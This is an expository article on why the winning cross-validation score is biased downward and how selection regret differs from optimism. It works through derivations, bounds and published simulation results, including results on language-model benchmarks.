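# The bias and risk of choosing a model by its lowest cross-validation error

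## Candidates, folds and the errors being compared

Cross-validation estimates how well a learning procedure will predict data it was not trained on. The analyst splits the available examples into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers use the method both to estimate the error of a single procedure and to choose among several, by running them all on the same splits and picking the one with the lowest error.

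Choosing the procedure with the lowest cross-validation error creates two problems. That error is on average lower than the procedure's error on new data, so reporting it makes the procedure look better than it is. The chosen procedure may also be worse than another candidate. Both problems come from noise in the cross-validation scores, but one can be large while the other is zero.

### Loss, risk and training error

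An example is one observation, usually an input together with its correct answer: a patient's measurements, say, and whether that patient returned to hospital within a month. A model is a fixed rule that turns inputs into predictions. A *loss* function grades each prediction. For yes/no questions the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; for numerical predictions it is often the squared difference between prediction and truth. Losses lie between 0 and $L$ throughout, so $L = 1$ for the zero-one loss. (Squared error has no such ceiling unless outcomes and predictions stay within a known range.)

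The *risk* of a model $f$ is its expected loss on a new example $Z$ from the same source as the data, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f, Z)]$. Under zero-one loss, this is the share of future cases the model gets wrong. Nobody can compute it because the distribution of $Z$ is unknown.

A *candidate* is a complete learning procedure, with all its settings fixed, that takes a training set and returns a model. Arlot and Celisse (2018), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, call this a statistical algorithm. A decision tree limited to two questions and one limited to five are two candidates, even if the software presents them as one method with an adjustable setting. A comparison has $M$ candidates. The same candidate will generally return models with different risks when given different training sets, and much of what follows depends on this.

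The easiest estimate of risk to compute is the training error, the average loss on the examples used to fit the model, but it can be worthless. A candidate that memorises every training input with its answer, and tosses a coin for any other input, has zero training error (as long as no input occurs twice with different answers) but is wrong half the time on new patients. Ordinary candidates have a milder form of this problem. Any finite sample contains accidental patterns, and a procedure that minimises error on the sample will fit them along with the real pattern. The psychologist Edward Cureton wrote in 1951 that least squares "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data" (reprinted in de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019, *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*). Because the training error is measured on the same sample, fitting these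 accidents lowers it without improving predictions for new patients.

Training error typically underestimates a candidate's error on new data, and the gap is larger for more flexible candidates because they can fit more of the chance patterns in the training data. Ranking candidates by training error therefore tends to favour the most flexible one.

### K-fold cross-validation

Testing on fresh examples removes the problem. The analyst could set some data aside permanently, but those examples are then unavailable for training, and a small test set gives a noisy error estimate. K-fold cross-validation uses each example for both training and testing, in different rounds.

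For example, we might compare $M = 3$ candidates (a shallow, a medium and a deep decision tree) by their zero-one loss, using $n = 100$ patients split into $K = 5$ folds.

1. Shuffle the patients and cut them into 5 folds. The held-out fold size is $v = n/K = 20$.
2. Put fold 1 aside and train each candidate on the other $n - v = 80$ patients.
3. Have each of the three resulting models predict the 20 patients in fold 1, and record the losses.
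4. Do the same with folds 2 to 5 as the part left out. Each candidate has now produced five *fold-trained models* and 100 predictions, one per patient, always from a model that had not seen that patient.
5. Average the 100 losses of each candidate. This is its *cross-validation score*.
6. Declare the candidate with the lowest score the *winner*, and train it once more on all 100 patients. This last step is the *refit*.

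Suppose the medium tree makes 4, 3, 5, 3 and 4 mistakes on the five folds. That is 19 in all, a score of 0.19. If the shallow tree makes 22 mistakes and the deep tree 25, the medium tree wins. In symbols, the score of candidate $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i \in \text{fold } k} \ell\big(f_j^{(-k)}, Z_i\big),$$

where $f_j^{(-k)}$ is the model that candidate $j$ returns when fold $k$ is missing from its training set. With $K = n$ each fold holds a single example, and the procedure goes by the name of leave-one-out.

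Comparing the candidates took fifteen training runs, and refitting the chosen one took a sixteenth. The sixteenth model goes into use, but it is the only one that was not tested on held-out patients.

In 1931 Selmer Larson split the sample of an educational study at random to see how much a regression's apparent accuracy shrank on new data, and de Rooij and colleagues credit Charles Mosier with two-fold cross-validation in 1951. This early work used data splitting to assess predictors. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, also used it to choose between them, and saw that assessing such a choice takes a "two-deep" analysis, now known as nested cross-validation. Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, described a scheme that leaves out groups of observations and picks the predictor with the smallest average discrepancy. He and Stone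 had arrived at cross-validation independently, according to Christensen and Johnson (2008) in *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser*.

### Four quantities for one candidate

There are several things that the medium tree's 0.19 might be an estimate of. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, separates them and links them in a chain. For candidate $j$ they are:

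- $S_j$, the cross-validation score. This is the only one the analyst can compute.
- $\bar R_j$, the average risk of the $K$ fold-trained models. To find it for the medium tree, one would test each of its five models on an unlimited supply of new patients and average the five error rates.
- $\mu_j(t)$, the expected risk at training size $t$: the average risk of the models that the candidate returns, over all the training sets of $t$ examples that might have turned up. It is a fixed number, with no luck left in it. Two sizes matter, $n - v$ and $n$ (80 and 100 in the example).
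- $R_j$, the risk of the refitted model, the one trained on all $n$ examples actually in hand.

The chain runs

$$S_j \;\to\; \bar R_j \;\to\; \mu_j(n-v) \;\to\; \mu_j(n) \;\to\; R_j ,$$

and each arrow has its own cause.

The score $S_j$ differs from $\bar R_j$ because each fold-trained model was tested on 20 patients, who may have been easier or harder to predict than patients in general. $\bar R_j$ differs from $\mu_j(n-v)$ because the five models were trained on five particular sets of 80 patients, and other sets would have given better or worse trees. Together these two differences make up the noise of the score around $\mu_j(n-v)$.

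If the 100 losses were independent, a score of 0.19 would have a standard error of about 0.04, already larger than the medium tree's lead over the shallow one. But the losses are not independent, because any two of the five training sets share 60 patients, and each patient is used to train four models and test the fifth. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, measured the effect for a penalised logistic regression with 90 observations of 1,000 features. Intervals from the simple formula, which assumes independence, were built to miss the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. This is a hard case because there are far more features than observations, and the shortfall in width will often be smaller. Still, the simple formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because the correlations between the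 losses are typically positive.

The third arrow, from $\mu_j(n-v)$ to $\mu_j(n)$, is different in kind. It involves no luck at all. The fold-trained models had 80 examples to learn from and the refitted model has 100, so the score describes a slightly worse-trained version of the candidate. Stone had already remarked that the leave-one-out score belongs to samples of $n - 1$, and thought this "conservatism" a small price. As Arlot and Celisse explain, the resulting bias is usually upward, and provably so when the candidate's risk falls as the training set grows. Not every candidate is so well behaved: the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, has no such guarantee. (Bates and colleagues write at one point that the score is typically *smaller* than the error at full size. That looks like a slip, since it would mean that models usually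 get worse with more data.)

The size of this gap depends on the problem. In a simulated linear prediction task, *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports an expected absolute error of about 0.861 with 80 training examples and 0.851 with 90, a difference too small to see against the scatter of the scores. The gap should be small relative to the noise when a model has few parameters relative to the data, because the gap then shrinks like $1/n$ while the noise shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. But Bates and colleagues point out that if the number of features grows in proportion to $n$ and $K$ stays fixed, the gap for a dense linear model approaches a constant above zero, and that sparse regression methods can behave quite differently at the two training sizes.

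The last arrow, from $\mu_j(n)$ to $R_j$, reintroduces chance because the refitted model comes from one particular training set, and its risk may be above or below the average for sets of that size. For ordinary least squares, the cross-validation score doesn't reflect this difference, even though it comes from the same data. Bates and colleagues prove that in a linear model with Gaussian noise of constant variance, once the inputs are fixed, the score is statistically independent of the fitted model's risk. The risk depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, the score depends only on the residuals, and in this model coefficients and residuals are independent. A score from a second data set, with the same inputs and fresh outcomes, would therefore be an equally good estimate of the fitted model's risk.

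The theorem covers one kind of candidate, and its practical importance depends on dimension. When the number of coefficients stays fixed and $n$ grows, the difference between $R_j$ and $\mu_j(n)$ becomes small relative to the noise in the score. When the number of coefficients grows along with $n$, the difference remains large enough to matter, and cross-validation estimates $\mu_j(n)$ measurably better than it estimates $R_j$. Lei shows that consecutive errors in the chain are all close to each other when the candidate is stable, meaning that its loss changes little when one training example is removed or replaced.

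### Optimism and selection regret

With several candidates, write $w$ for the winner, the candidate with the lowest $S_j$. Write $o$ for the *oracle*, the candidate that one would choose if the true risks were known, which is the one with the lowest $R_j$. The two costs of choosing are then

$$\text{optimism} = R_w - S_w, \qquad \text{selection regret} = R_w - R_o .$$

Optimism compares the winner's risk with its own cross-validation error. Selection regret, which some authors call the excess risk of selection, compares the winner's risk with that of the best candidate on the list and is never negative. The comparison is with the listed candidates, not the best possible predictor, so if all three trees are poor and the least poor wins, the regret is zero. Both definitions also work with $\bar R_j$ in place of $R_j$. They then describe the fold-trained models instead of the refitted one, and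 results are easier to prove because the held-out examples test the fold-trained models directly.

The word optimism also has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Lei traces it to a 1986 paper by Bradley Efron, where it means the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. The winner's score uses only held-out predictions, so it contains no training error, but it can still be too low.

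Two invented cases show how far the two costs can come apart.

| | Shallow tree | Medium tree | Deep tree | Winner | Optimism | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, true risk | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | | | |
| Case A, score | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | medium | 0.08 | 0 |
| Case B, true risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | | | |
| Case B, score | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.36 | medium | 0 | 0.10 |

In case A the 100 patients happened to be easy ones, and all three scores are 0.08 too low. Because the candidates share this error, their order doesn't change, and the right tree wins with a badly misleading score. In case B the winner's score is exactly right, but the shallow tree scored badly by chance on the held-out patients and lost when it should have won by a wide margin. A large fresh test of the winner would reveal the problem in case A. In case B it would confirm the winner's score of 0.30 but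 wouldn't reveal that another candidate had a risk of 0.20. As Arlot and Celisse put it, choosing well depends on getting the sign of the difference between two candidates right, especially when they are close to the oracle. The accuracy of each individual score matters less.

None of this makes the individual scores biased in the candidates' favour. Fix one candidate before anyone looks at the data. Each of its $n$ held-out losses comes from a model with $n - v$ training examples and a test example that is new to that model, so each loss has expectation $\mu_j(n-v)$. Expectations add up whether or not the losses are correlated, and therefore

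$$\mathbb{E}[S_j] = \mathbb{E}[\bar R_j] = \mu_j(n-v).$$

The score of a candidate fixed in advance is thus unbiased for its expected risk at the smaller training size. Relative to the risk of the refitted model, its expected optimism is $\mu_j(n) - \mu_j(n-v)$, which is zero or slightly negative for any candidate that improves with more data. If the winner among such candidates has a score that is too low on average, the selection must have caused the bias. Arlot and Celisse treat this bias as different in nature from the bias due to training size, because it arises from using the same data to score the candidates and to choose among them.

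## Why the lowest score is too low

The lowest of several unbiased scores is biased downward. Suppose two candidates each have a true risk of 0.20, and their scores are independent and equally likely to be 0.16 or 0.24. Each score is right on average, but at least one of them is 0.16 in three cases out of four. The lower score therefore averages $\tfrac34(0.16) + \tfrac14(0.24) = 0.18$, which is two percentage points below the true risk.

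The general argument is just as short. Write $\mu_j$ for $\mu_j(n-v)$, the expected risk that $S_j$ estimates without bias, and for now let the oracle $o$ be the candidate with the smallest $\mu_j$. The lowest score can never be above the oracle's score, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j S_j\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[S_o] \;=\; \mu_o .$$

*Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) uses this inequality for models tuned with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that corrects the training error for the model's flexibility. The step requires only unbiased scores, although the paper doesn't study cross-validation. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the two sides are equal exactly when every truly best candidate is certain to get the lowest score. If two candidates tie for best, their scores would have to agree on every possible data set. These conditions are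 rarely met in practice, so the inequality is almost always strict.

The winner's optimism splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mu_w - S_w]}_{\text{optimism}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mu_w - \mu_o]}_{\text{selection regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mu_o - \mathbb{E}[S_w]}_{\text{shortfall}} .$$

(Using $\mu_j$ instead of $R_j$ leaves out the effects of the refit.) The shortfall is the distance from the smallest true risk down to the average winning score. Neither regret nor shortfall can be negative, so expected optimism is at least as large as expected regret, and any upper bound on optimism also bounds regret. Tibshirani and Rosset studied optimism partly for this reason. In the example with two candidates, the regret is zero because it doesn't matter which one wins, so the two points of optimism are all shortfall.

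A better estimator of the smallest risk cannot, in general, eliminate the bias. Van Hasselt cites a 1968 proof that no estimator of the better of two normal means is unbiased for every pair of means. The expected value of a reasonable estimator varies smoothly with the true risks, but the smallest risk has a kink wherever two candidates tie for the lowest, so the two cannot be equal everywhere.

### The size of the bias for equally good candidates

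Call $e_j = \mu_j - S_j$ the luck of candidate $j$. It is positive when the score is lower than it should be, and the winner's optimism is simply $e_w$. Suppose all $M$ candidates have the same risk and their luck is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The luckiest candidate then wins, and the expected optimism is

$$s\,g(M), \qquad g(M) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_M)\big],$$

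where the $Z_j$ are independent standard normal variables. There is no simple exact formula for $g(M)$, but there is a simple upper bound. For any $\theta > 0$,

$$e^{\theta g(M)} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta \max_j Z_j}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z_j}\big] \;=\; M e^{\theta^2/2}.$$

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second replaces the largest of $M$ positive terms by their sum. Taking logarithms gives $g(M) \le (\log M)/\theta + \theta/2$, and $\theta = \sqrt{2\log M}$ minimizes the right-hand side, so $g(M) \le \sqrt{2 \log M}$. Replacing a maximum by a sum is also the idea behind the union bound, and it works for dependent variables. The bound $s\sqrt{2\log M}$ therefore doesn't require independence, as Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values*. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and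 de la Peña, 2026) extends the argument to sums of any noise whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones.

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* estimates $g(M)$ as $(0.2069 \ln\ln M + 0.942)^4$, which gives about 2.50 for 100 candidates, compared with 3.03 from the bound.

Now take candidates that are all wrong on 20% of new examples. The score of a fixed model on $n$ independent test examples has standard deviation $s = \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / n}$, which is 4 percentage points for $n = 100$ and 0.4 points for $n = 10{,}000$. The expected optimism, in percentage points, is then:

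| Candidates $M$ | $g(M)$ | $\sqrt{2\log M}$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ | $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 13.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

With 100 examples and 100 candidates, the winner appears to be wrong 10% of the time when it is really wrong 20% of the time. The Gaussian model slightly overestimates this gap, because an error rate on 100 examples can't fall below zero and has a thinner lower tail than a normal curve. The exact binomial distribution gives a gap of 6.0 percentage points for 10 candidates and 9.4 for 100. In cross-validation there is also an error in the other direction, because held-out losses are typically positively correlated and this formula then underestimates $s$.

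In the table, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles the optimism, whereas a hundredfold increase in test examples divides it by ten. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) shows that the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate holds for tied models under any correlation between their scores, so halving the optimism takes about four times as many examples.

A simulation by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, comes close to this idealised case. They tested identical candidates, all with a true accuracy of about 59.6%, on the same 500 items. The best score exceeded the true accuracy by 1.5 points with 3 candidates, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50. The Gaussian formula for independent scores gives 1.9, 3.4 and 4.9. The simulated values are lower, as expected when the same items are difficult for all candidates. The best of 50 candidates outscored the best of 3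 in 94% of the trials, although every candidate was equally good. A team can therefore look better than its rival only because it tried more settings.

### Shared luck and real differences

When all candidates face the same test examples, an easy sample helps them all. Suppose every pair of scores has correlation $\rho \ge 0$. Gaussian luck of this kind splits into a common part and an individual part, a device that also appears in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026):

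$$e_j = s\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,A + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,B_j\big),$$

with $A$ and all the $B_j$ independent standard normals. The common part $A$ moves every score by the same amount, so it has no influence on who wins, and it averages to zero. Selection works only on the $B_j$. For equally good candidates the expected optimism is therefore

$$s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;g(M).$$

At $\rho = 0.75$ the 6.2 points for ten candidates become 3.1, and at $\rho = 0.9$ they become 1.9.

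Correlations like these are plausible. Let two classifiers have the same error rate $p$, and let $d$ be the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right. Then the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 1 - d/(2p(1-p))$. With $p = 0.2$, a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to $d = 0.08$, or 8 examples in 100. Neighbouring settings of the same method can easily be that similar.

The correlation reduces only the *average* optimism. The common part of the error still makes the winner's score wrong on any particular data set, as in case A of the three trees. Easy and hard samples balance out over many data sets, but an analyst with only one data set can still be badly misled.

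Negative correlation between the scores increases the optimism. In the example with two candidates, suppose that one score is 0.16 whenever the other is 0.24. The lower score is then always 0.16, and the optimism is four points instead of two. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) proves that, for Gaussian noise, dependence can raise the expected maximum to at most $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$ times its value for independent noise with one additional noise-free candidate.

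Real differences between candidates also reduce optimism. The winner's luck can't exceed the luck of the luckiest candidate, and with tied candidates the two are equal. For a given amount of noise, ties are thus the worst case, and de la Pena and colleagues prove a matching result for the shortfall. With two candidates the effect has a closed form. Let their risks differ by $\Delta$ and their luck be independent and Gaussian, and write $\phi$ for the standard normal density. The expected optimism is

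$$s\sqrt{2}\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

With $s$ at 4 points, the optimism is 2.3 points for a tie, 1.5 points when the risks are 5 points apart, and less than half a point when they are 10 points apart. When the risks are 5 points apart, the worse candidate wins 19% of the time, so regret makes up about 0.9 of the 1.5 points. The optimism is largest for a tie, even though the regret is then zero.

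With more candidates, what counts is how many are close enough to the best to win by luck. If seven out of ten are 15 points worse than the other three, they almost never win, and the optimism is close to that of three candidates, 3.4 points instead of 6.2. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula for a more gradual spread. In the notation used here, if the true risks are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected optimism is

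$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\;g(M).$$

With ten candidates and $s = 4$ points, the optimism is 4.4 points when $\tau$ is 4 points and 1.9 points when $\tau$ is 12 points.

Both effects occur together in public rankings of language models. Xu and colleagues analyzed the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, where two models tied for the lead at 79.2%. If the scores were independent and the models equally good, the optimism in the top score would be about 4.9 points. Xu and colleagues estimated it at 0.90 points by resampling the tasks and ranking the models again each time. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates for the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

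### The worst case over all kinds of noise

All of these formulas assume a shape for the noise. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, ask how large the bias can get if one assumes only that each score is unbiased and has a finite variance. Let $V$ be the sum of the $M$ variances. They look for the smallest constant $c$ such that

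$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j e_j\big] \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{V}$$

always holds. The left-hand side is the expected luck of the luckiest candidate, so it is at least as large as the optimism, the shortfall and the regret. The constant depends on what one knows about the dependence between scores:

| What one assumes about the noise | Constant $c$ | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | $\sqrt{(M-1)/M}$ | 0.707 | 0.949 | 0.990 |
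| No pair is negatively correlated | $(M-1)/M$ | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Independent | $\sqrt{(M-1)/(2M)}$ | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Independent and identically distributed | $(M-1)/\sqrt{M(2M-1)}$ | 0.408 | 0.653 | 0.696 |
| *For comparison: independent, identical Gaussians* | $g(M)/\sqrt{M}$ | 0.399 | 0.487 | 0.318 |

The first constant dates back to Terje Aven in 1985 and the fourth to work from 1954. The second and third are new. Viakhirev and colleagues checked all their theorems in the proof assistant Lean. Each constant is sharp, meaning that some noise distribution in its class reaches it exactly.

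The first two constants follow from one inequality. Among any $M$ numbers, the largest exceeds their mean by at most $\sqrt{(M-1)/M}$ times the square root of their summed squared deviations from that mean. Applying this to the luck of the candidates and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j e_j\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{M-1}{M}}\;\sqrt{V - M\,\mathbb{E}[\bar e^{\,2}]},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average luck of all candidates. The subtracted term is the luck they share. With no further assumption it could be zero, which leaves the first constant. If no pair is negatively correlated, $\mathbb{E}[\bar e^{\,2}]$ is at least $V/M^2$, and the second constant follows. When all scores have standard deviation $s$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the right-hand side equals $s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(M-1)/\sqrt{M}$, so the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ survives without any Gaussian assumption.

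The independent case needs a different and much longer proof, because this inequality gives the same bound for independent noise as for noise that is only uncorrelated. In the extreme case that reaches the third constant, one candidate has no noise, while the others have rare lucky errors of different sizes. The noise distributions therefore differ in the worst independent case, contrary to van Hasselt's suggestion that they would be identical.

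The constants are useful for a few candidates. For $M$ between 2 and 5, the constant for independent scores is 18% to 25% above the Gaussian value. The bounds become loose for large $M$ because $V$ adds up the variances of all the candidates. If each score has standard deviation $s$, then $\sqrt V = s\sqrt M$, so the bounds grow like $\sqrt M$, while Gaussian optimism grows only like $\sqrt{2\log M}$. For candidates with 20% error and 100 test examples, the independent bound is 8.5 points with 10 candidates, compared with 6.2 for Gaussian noise. With 100 candidates it is 28 points, which is more than the error rate itself. To reach that bound, the noise would have to produce rare scores extremely far below the true error, which is impossible for an average of 100 losses between 0 and 1.

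The same theorems come with a claim about "the cross-validation estimator", a term that is easy to misread. In this paper, as in van Hasselt's, it means choosing a candidate with one set of scores and then taking an *independent* estimate of its performance, rather than using the winner's own cross-validation score $S_w$. The independent estimate has no optimism. It is biased as an estimate of the best candidate's performance only because the wrong candidate may have won, and the size of that bias is the expected selection regret. The paper's corollary, which is separate from its bound on the lowest score, therefore bounds regret with the same constants and settles a conjecture of van Hasselt's that had $c = 1$.

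### Shared and separate test items

Viakhirev and colleagues compared their ceilings with 448 simulated selection pipelines. One group used eight configurations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tested on four question sets. The configurations differed in whether answers were randomly sampled, whether the prompt had zero or five worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. The other group used up to 16 small classifiers on standard data sets of digits, tumours and wines. Every candidate answered every item once, and its average over all items counted as its true performance. The simulations then drew items at random, 20,000 times per pipeline, and picked the candidate with the best score on each draw.

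In one design all candidates faced the same items. In the other, the budget was divided so that each candidate got its own. With eight configurations and a budget of 64 items, that means 64 shared items or 8 separate items each. The paper uses "optimism" for what is here the shortfall, so its regret has to be added to get optimism in the present sense. In percentage points of accuracy:

| Question set | Items | Shortfall | Selection regret | Optimism |
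|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | shared | 3.09 | 0.44 | 3.53 |
| MMLU-Pro | separate | 18.87 | 2.54 | 21.41 |
| GSM8K | shared | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| GSM8K | separate | 6.87 | 0.45 | 7.32 |
| ARC-Challenge | shared | 1.75 | 0.42 | 2.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | separate | 8.18 | 0.30 | 8.48 |
| MATH-500 | shared | 1.19 | 0.92 | 2.11 |
| MATH-500 | separate | 13.71 | 1.39 | 15.10 |

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the shortfall was 3.09 points with shared items and 18.87 with separate ones, a factor of 6.1. Using separate items leaves an eighth as many, which multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8. The remaining factor of about 2.2 presumably reflects the loss of shared luck and the smaller effect of real differences when the noise is larger. Across all pipelines the median factor was 4.85, and the shortfall was smaller with shared items in all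 220 comparisons that were precise enough to judge. However, the regret on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge was slightly lower with separate items.

The budget in this comparison is the number of items. The eight configurations produce 512 answers with shared items and only 64 with separate items, so sharing helps someone who is short of labelled examples, not computing time. This is the usual situation in cross-validation, where all candidates use the same folds. The relevant constant there is usually $(M-1)/M$, but the correlations are worth checking because the pool of 16 classifiers on the wine data contained a negatively correlated pair.

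None of the pipelines exceeded its ceiling, and most stayed well below it. The median ratio of the luckiest candidate's expected luck to the ceiling was 0.75 with separate items and 0.37 with shared ones. A Gaussian model with the same correlations was often much closer. For MMLU-Pro with 64 shared items, it predicted a shortfall of 3.05 points, compared with a ceiling of 14.86. Its predictions are too high when there are few items and the candidates are nearly perfect. With eight separate items per classifier on the breast-cancer data, it predicted 7.9 points and the simulation gave 2.4, because a candidate with a true accuracy above 95% can score less than 5 points above it. The median ratio of simulated to Gaussian shortfall rose from 0.60 with a budget of 16 items to 0.96 with 1,024.

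Viakhirev and colleagues never retrain a candidate, so their experiments omit an important source of noise in cross-validation, the variation between training sets. Their inequalities do cover K-fold scores as estimates of $\mu_j(n-v)$, as long as $V$ includes this variation, but their measured values reflect only the random choice of test items. Measuring the optimism of cross-validation requires repeating the training as well, as Varma and Simon did in a 2006 simulation.

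## How large the optimism was in experiments

### Data with nothing to learn

Optimism is easiest to measure on data whose inputs carry no information about the answer. If two classes are equally common, every classifier has a risk of 50% on such data, so the optimism is the amount by which the winner's cross-validation error falls below 50%. The selection regret is zero because all candidates have the same risk.

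Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, built such data to resemble microarray studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 20 samples per class and 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene measurements. They tuned two classifiers on each data set. The first, shrunken centroids, assigns a sample to the class with the closer average profile, after pulling the two averages together by an adjustable amount, which they chose by 10-fold cross-validation. The second, a support vector machine (SVM), looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. They gave it the three genes that differed most between the classes in each training set and chose its two settings from a grid by leave-one-out cross-validation. They then refitted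 each classifier with its chosen settings to all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones.

| | Winner's mean score | Mean true error | Data sets with a score below 30% | Data sets with a gap above 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| SVM | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 25.3% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The table gives 22.2% as the share of data sets on which the SVM's cross-validation error was below 30%, while the abstract gives 38%. The table is more believable, because the true error was 50%, so any estimate below 30% was more than 20 points too low, and only 25.3% of the data sets had a gap that large.

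The SVM had a smaller average gap but more very large gaps, so its scores must have varied more. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 15 to 18 points, about twice the 8 points that the simple formula gives for 40 independent losses, so the leave-one-out losses are probably strongly correlated here.

Varma and Simon divide the total bias into two parts. *Parameter selection bias* comes from taking the lowest score and always makes the score too low. *Inherent bias* is present even with a single candidate and usually makes the score too high, because the training sets are smaller. On real data the two can partly cancel, so a small gap doesn't prove that selection was harmless. In the simulation a larger training set couldn't have helped, so selection accounts for all of the 12.2 and 8.3 points. It may account for slightly more, because leaving out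 a sample puts its class in the minority among the rest, which raises the scores of useless classifiers slightly above 50%.

Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008), in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, tried far more candidates. They gave 100 examples random labels and scored up to a million classifiers on them by leave-one-out cross-validation, using a shortcut formula that avoids retraining. Each classifier was a regularised linear model whose inputs measured how close an example was to some randomly placed points. The last column of the table gives the values of the Gaussian formula for independent scores, $s\,g(M)$, with $s = 5$ points.

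| Candidates $M$ | Winner's score | Optimism (points) | $s\,g(M)$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.1% | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 31.0% | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 25.2% | 24.8 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 20.4% | 29.6 | 19.3 |
| 100,000 | 16.8% | 33.2 | 22.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4% | 35.6 | 24.3 |

The best of a million classifiers seemed to predict coin tosses with 86% accuracy. That row comes from a single data set, while the one above it averages ten and the others average 500. In every row, the measured optimism is about 1.5 times the formula's value, so the formula gets the growth with $M$ right but underestimates the noise, presumably because the held-out losses are again correlated.

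On five real data sets, Rao and colleagues used half of the examples for cross-validation and the other half as a test. Among 2,000 candidates, the one with the best cross-validation score did 3.5 to 13 points worse on the test half than in cross-validation. Even with 100 candidates, the gaps were 3.0 to 9.9 points. The figures for 2,000 candidates come from one split each, so they partly reflect chance in how the data were split.

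### Tuning one method and choosing among ten

Gene measurements tend to vary together, so independent random numbers imitate them poorly. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, therefore kept real gene measurements and shuffled the class labels. They used a colon cancer study with 62 samples and a prostate cancer study with 102, shuffled the labels in each study 20 times, and ran 124 classifier variants with 5-fold cross-validation. The variants covered ten common methods with different settings, numbers of genes and ways of selecting the genes, which is roughly what a statistician might try in practice.

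| Median over 20 shuffles | Variants | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, no selection | | 43% | 52% |
| Lowest score, nearest neighbours only | 45 | 33% | 43% |
| Lowest score, all ten methods, gene selection fixed | 16 | 34% | 46% |
| Lowest score, everything | 124 | 31% | 41% |

The prostate figure is easier to interpret because the two classes are almost equal in size. The true error is therefore close to 50%, and the best score is about 9 points too low. The Gaussian formula gives a gap of 12.8 points for 124 independent scores.

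In the colon data, 40 of the 62 samples are tumours, so a classifier that always predicts "tumour" is wrong only 35.5% of the time. Neural networks, SVMs and shrunken centroids had median errors of 36% or 37% on the shuffled labels, which suggests that they mostly predicted "tumour". Some variants really were better than others, so the drop from 43% to 31% reflects both optimism and real differences. Compared with always predicting "tumour", the best score was 4 or 5 points too low.

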